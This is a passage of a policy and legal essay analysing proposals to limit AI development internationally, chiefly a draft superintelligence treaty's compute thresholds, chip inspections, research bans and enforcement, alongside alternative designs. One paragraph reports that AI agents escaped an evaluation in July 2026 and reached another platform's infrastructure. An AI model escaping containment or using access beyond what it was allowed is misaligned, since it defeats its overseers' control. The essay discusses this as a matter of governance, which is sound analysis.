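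The Assembly has at least arranged an occasion for states to take that step. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's following session. A government that wanted recognition could propose a sentence there on the loss of human control. It would need to win over the United States, which led the Assembly's first resolution on AI but now rejects global governance of it. It would also need to persuade countries still waiting for access to the technology that the sentence would not be used to deny it to them.

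## What a binding limit on AI development would contain

No text that governments have adopted would stop a laboratory from training a more capable AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to control it. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet want such a treaty, but the draft's fifteen articles settle many details that governments have avoided.

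In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and not to permit work that "materially advance[s]" towards it. A state can validly promise this, since it may accept almost any limit by treaty. But the promise binds governments, not companies, so each party would also need national laws. The United States passed such a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its industry.

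The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. A laboratory could not plead a peaceful purpose, although the Biological Weapons Convention allows that defence. The treaty therefore depends heavily on setting the computing limits correctly.

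### Computing thresholds

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal settings through an enormous number of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft counts these operations and sets a separate limit on unsupervised chips.

| Limit | Amount | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train a new model beyond this |
| Post-training threshold | 10²³ operations | Nobody may train an existing model further than this |
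| Monitored threshold | 10²² operations | The developer must report the training in advance and obtain approval |
| Chip limit | 16 H100s or their equivalent | Larger groups of chips must be in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s, AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running fairly efficiently, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the monitored threshold in a week and the strict one in two years. An amateur could therefore train a small model without supervision but would struggle to break the ban.

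Many companies already train models above the strict threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the threshold allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed it. People could keep using these models, but developers would need an exemption to train another above the threshold. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

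For training runs between the monitored and strict thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors must be on site and give written approval, and either can refuse. A Brazilian company training a medium-sized model in São Paulo would need permission from two foreign governments. Brazil could lawfully agree to this by joining the treaty, but it would be an unusual concession for a sovereign state.

Critics of computing thresholds object that they become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match a model at the strict threshold with only 10²² operations and would not have to report it. They reply that the treaty also bans research into such algorithms and lets officials lower the thresholds. They would prefer to limit what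 a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the thresholds depend on the research ban, which is much harder to enforce.

The draft also deals mostly with training, because in August 2025 its drafters did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Trained models can cause other kinds of harm. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A training limit that took effect that month would have come too late to prevent this. A treaty negotiated now would probably also have to supervise what existing models do, which the drafters expected to be more intrusive.

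### Research

Article VIII restricts research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify this work as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited. Governments could not fund or host prohibited research, and nobody could lawfully teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

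A government can take on this duty towards other states by consenting to it, but it cannot give away its citizens' rights. The two main human rights covenants protect research and the sharing of information, though the exemption for particular applications would make the restrictions easier to justify. National constitutions may be stricter. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule is compatible with free speech.

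The draft requires governments to penalise prohibited research, but in an emergency it lets the head of the technical body change the boundaries of restricted research with immediate effect for thirty days. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may not convict people of a crime for something that was not an offence when they did it. A government would therefore have to publish each change before punishing anyone for ignoring it.

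### Inspecting chips and people

Scher and colleagues would inspect chips rather than software, because chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Software may seem much harder to inspect than uranium, since anyone can copy it and it gives off no radiation.

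Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent large-scale training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

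Detection would work best for large sites. The drafters think 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000, for example from satellite images and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But a hidden group of 100 H100s could reach the strict threshold in 117 days. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their articles give states 120 days to register every group of more than sixteen chips, although their own timetable does not reach the smallest groups until the second year.

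Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually reduce the need for inspectors. The drafters rely on an estimate that devices secure enough for rival states to use with each other would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Finke notes that some researchers imagine a system in which states hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down. Without such a system, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

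Research is harder to check than chips. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret project, but they would probably miss a few people working on an unusual method with ordinary computers.

A state may not send officials into another's territory without a rule that permits it, so inspections require consent. Under Article X of the draft treaty, a party must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors may make up to twenty visits a year to each country. However, each inspection needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons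 Convention, by contrast, no single state can block an inspection. If an inspection were vetoed under the draft, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which they are expected to use anyway.

### A council of two

The executive council could admit other members later, but at first the United States and China would make all the main decisions together. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could amend the treaty for everyone without their agreement.

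An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to provide otherwise. A state that joined would therefore be consenting in advance to amendments it had not seen, and could avoid them only by withdrawing. The Montreal Protocol can also bind a party to a decision it opposed, but only after that party has had a chance to vote. Most parliaments would be reluctant to give two foreign governments so much power.

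Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not simply join because China claims it and few governments recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement would allow inspections without settling who has the authority to consent for Taiwan, although China would have to tolerate the ambiguity.

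### Measures against states outside the treaty

The draft restricts non-parties' access to AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties these chips or the machines that make them. Article XII also authorises "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against any state that seems to be developing superintelligence.

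| Measure | Is it lawful without the non-party's consent? |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or chipmaking machines | Usually, unless a trade agreement forbids it |
| Refusing visas | Usually |
| Freezing the government's assets | Doubtful, except as a countermeasure after it has broken an obligation |
| Sabotaging a data centre through a cyberattack | Normally not, and serious damage could amount to a use of force |
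| Seizing chips on its territory | No, unless the Security Council authorises it |
| Bombing a data centre | Only in lawful self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation |

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, but did breach a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. States therefore need no AI treaty to refuse to sell chips, as long as they have not already promised to trade.

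Many states have made such promises in the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules restrict export bans between members. The rules make exceptions for security, but in 2019 a WTO panel rejected the view that each government alone decides when they apply. A ban on exporting AI chips might well qualify for an exception. The draft also requires special authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with technology at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. A general refusal to sell those would be harder to defend. Parties could agree to give up their trade rights against one another, but not the rights of a country that stayed out.

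The treaty cannot make Protective Actions against non-parties lawful, because it can neither bind them nor override the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The draft's claim that the right of self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" does not change this, because a group of states cannot enlarge that right by agreement.

The presumption about intentions makes this clause especially dangerous. If a non-party trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, the draft would treat this as an attempt to build superintelligence, and so as a possible reason to attack, even though the country had never accepted a limit. The draft calls the trigger a "violation" of its articles, but a non-party cannot violate them.

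Scher and colleagues include the clause because they believe that states would attack such a project anyway once they understood the danger, and that a written rule would deter it more clearly and limit abuse. A state that used force would have to act proportionately, publish its reasons, and stop once the threat had ended. They also list precedents, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, but these show only that governments have taken such action.

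The clause could have some legal effect among the parties, since each could promise not to retaliate and give up its right to complain. States sometimes consent to intervention in advance, as members of the African Union have for genocide and a few other grave crimes. But the Union must decide collectively to intervene, while the draft lets any party act alone and has the council review the action afterwards. It is doubtful that a government can validly consent years ahead to an attack it opposes when it happens.

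The Security Council could supply the missing authority and extend the limit to every UN member. If the United States and China had agreed on a treaty, only Britain, France or Russia could still veto such a resolution. The draft mentions appealing to the Council only as one of the steps that should normally come before force.

### Leaving the treaty, or ending it

A party could withdraw from the draft treaty on the usual ground of extraordinary events, but only with twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to destroy its AI chip clusters and chipmaking machines or send them out of the country. This duty would rest on the state's own consent, because it remains a party until the notice expires. The drafters know of no earlier treaty that requires so much of a withdrawing state. The clause would make it harder for a state to build up AI hardware as a party and then leave with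 it, as North Korea did with nuclear technology, but it might also stop cautious governments from joining.

A state that left the agreement would have the same protection against force as any other non-party. The drafters also mention a physical safeguard, in which the United States and China would install switches that could permanently disable each other's chips. With the switches in place, a government could withdraw its consent but could not easily recover what it had agreed to give up.

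The draft sets no end date for the limit. Its drafters suggest conditions for lifting it, such as several years of success in making AI do what its designers intend, but the articles contain no such conditions. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limit in place by refusing to relax it.

Finke examined eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that they dealt mainly with how a single state could leave. None specified criteria for voiding the whole agreement, so Finke recommends that an agreement on AI end after five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for developing AI safely, covering systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years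 or let it lapse.

The idea comes from the ozone treaties, which began with research and added restrictions later. Finke reverses the order because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The restrictions would begin immediately, and governments would later settle the conditions for relaxing them.

States can accept a loss of freedom more easily if it ends on a set date. A government that agrees to a permanent ban has to trust that its successors will still want it, but to agree to a five-year limit it need only think that the next five years are too dangerous. It could sign alongside a much more worried government without the two first agreeing on how great the danger is. Countries behind in the technology would also know when they could renegotiate, and the limit could not be extended for them without their consent. Finke gives considerable weight to preserving this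 freedom, because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

The expiry date might have little to do with the danger, however. Companies could spend the last year preparing to resume, and could press governments not to renew the limit. A state that wanted to end the limit would only have to refuse an extension. Disagreement would therefore eventually end the limit under Finke's proposal, whereas the Institute's draft keeps the limit in place when states disagree. Most governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, but someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have good reason to reject it.

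The two proposals also differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke would require four months, so that members could respond if an outsider caught up. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. The Institute's draft requires twelve months, which protects everyone else from the state that is leaving.

### Lighter designs

A treaty need not contain every limit at the start. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and negotiate detailed protocols later, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety on 26 September 2026. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions could still set safeguards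 and standards.

This makes joining easier but can be slow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never joined it. An AI protocol might take effect only after companies had built the systems it was meant to prevent. To reduce that risk, the convention itself could impose a few immediate duties, such as giving notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues include such notices in their gradual path towards a full treaty, which starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and secure channels between their officials. The warning channel the two countries agreed on in September resembles one of these early steps.

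**Red lines** would prohibit particular capabilities instead of large-scale training. Finke's examples are a system that can copy itself without help and one that can carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a rule addresses the danger more directly and may never need relaxing. But states would have to agree on tests that developers could not cheat, and a developer might learn that its system had crossed a line only after building it. Red lines therefore seem better suited to controlling the release of a system than its development. One could combine the two approaches by using a computing threshold to decide which models need testing.

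Other countries could also act without the consent of the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, and EU members, should admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Each country may regulate its own market, subject to its trade agreements. However, these rules would put little pressure on a company that used its most dangerous system only in its own laboratory.

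**An international agency** could carry out inspections. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024) discussed such an agency but recommended "a light, agile structure", an AI office within the UN Secretariat. It also proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a laboratory, and states have not created the agency.

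More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados, urged states to agree within the next year on a framework with independent oversight. The General Assembly also planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Assembly can set up the agency but cannot give it the right to enter data centres. For that, states would have to accept agreements like those that nuclear inspectors work under.

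### Prosecuting people who break the limit

A ban on AI development would mainly have to restrain companies and researchers, while most weapons treaties were written for governments. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Pearce suggested that the designers of a ban should learn from the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, and its member states must help it obtain evidence and suspects. An AI treaty could borrow both rules, which would be useful when a company, its engineers and its computers are in different countries.

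Pearce acknowledges that the model fits imperfectly. The court cannot prosecute companies, and building a forbidden AI system may seem far less wicked than genocide. Pearce also thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The United States and China do not belong to the existing court. Members could add a new crime to its statute, but the court could not apply it to the nationals or territory of a member that had rejected the amendment.

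In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence to everyone else's detriment. The existing definition requires that there was an attack on a civilian population and that the accused knew of it. A researcher who hoped to cure cancer would not be guilty under that definition, however reckless the work.

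National penalties are more realistic, and the draft already requires them. Pearce points to the EU's AI Act, which can fine a company 35 million euros for using a prohibited system. Pearce also worries that a company could develop a system illegally in one country and profit from it in another. Treaty members could prevent this, at least in their own markets, by barring products that came from illegal development.

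### Who would bear the cost

The United States and China would have to give up the most, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would end the American lead. But the United States would gain little by stopping alone, because by their estimate the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint limit would at least restrain China too.

A binding limit might also make war less likely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what rivals might do if they feared that AI would soon give the United States overwhelming power over them. At worst, they might attack first. The United States could promise not to use such power to destroy them, but they would have reason to doubt the promise, because the United States might gain more by breaking it than it would lose in reputation, and a later government might have different intentions. Patell and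 Guest study promises about using powerful AI and treat a decision not to build it as a separate option. While it lasted, a verified limit on building powerful AI would make such promises less necessary. That would benefit the leading states, though their present governments evidently value the race more.

Countries behind in AI have the opposite worry, that the leaders will use a limit to exclude them. Access to existing systems can already disappear suddenly. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models over a security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone for 18 days.

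To reassure these countries, the Institute's draft makes chip sales between parties normally permissible and keeps existing AI available. But it would stop them from training models as large as those the leaders already have, and they would have no vote on relaxing the limit. Its articles also contain no fund like the one that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had proposed a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and training. Adding such a fund to the treaty, with fixed contributions and a vote for recipient countries, would give those countries a better reason to accept the limit.
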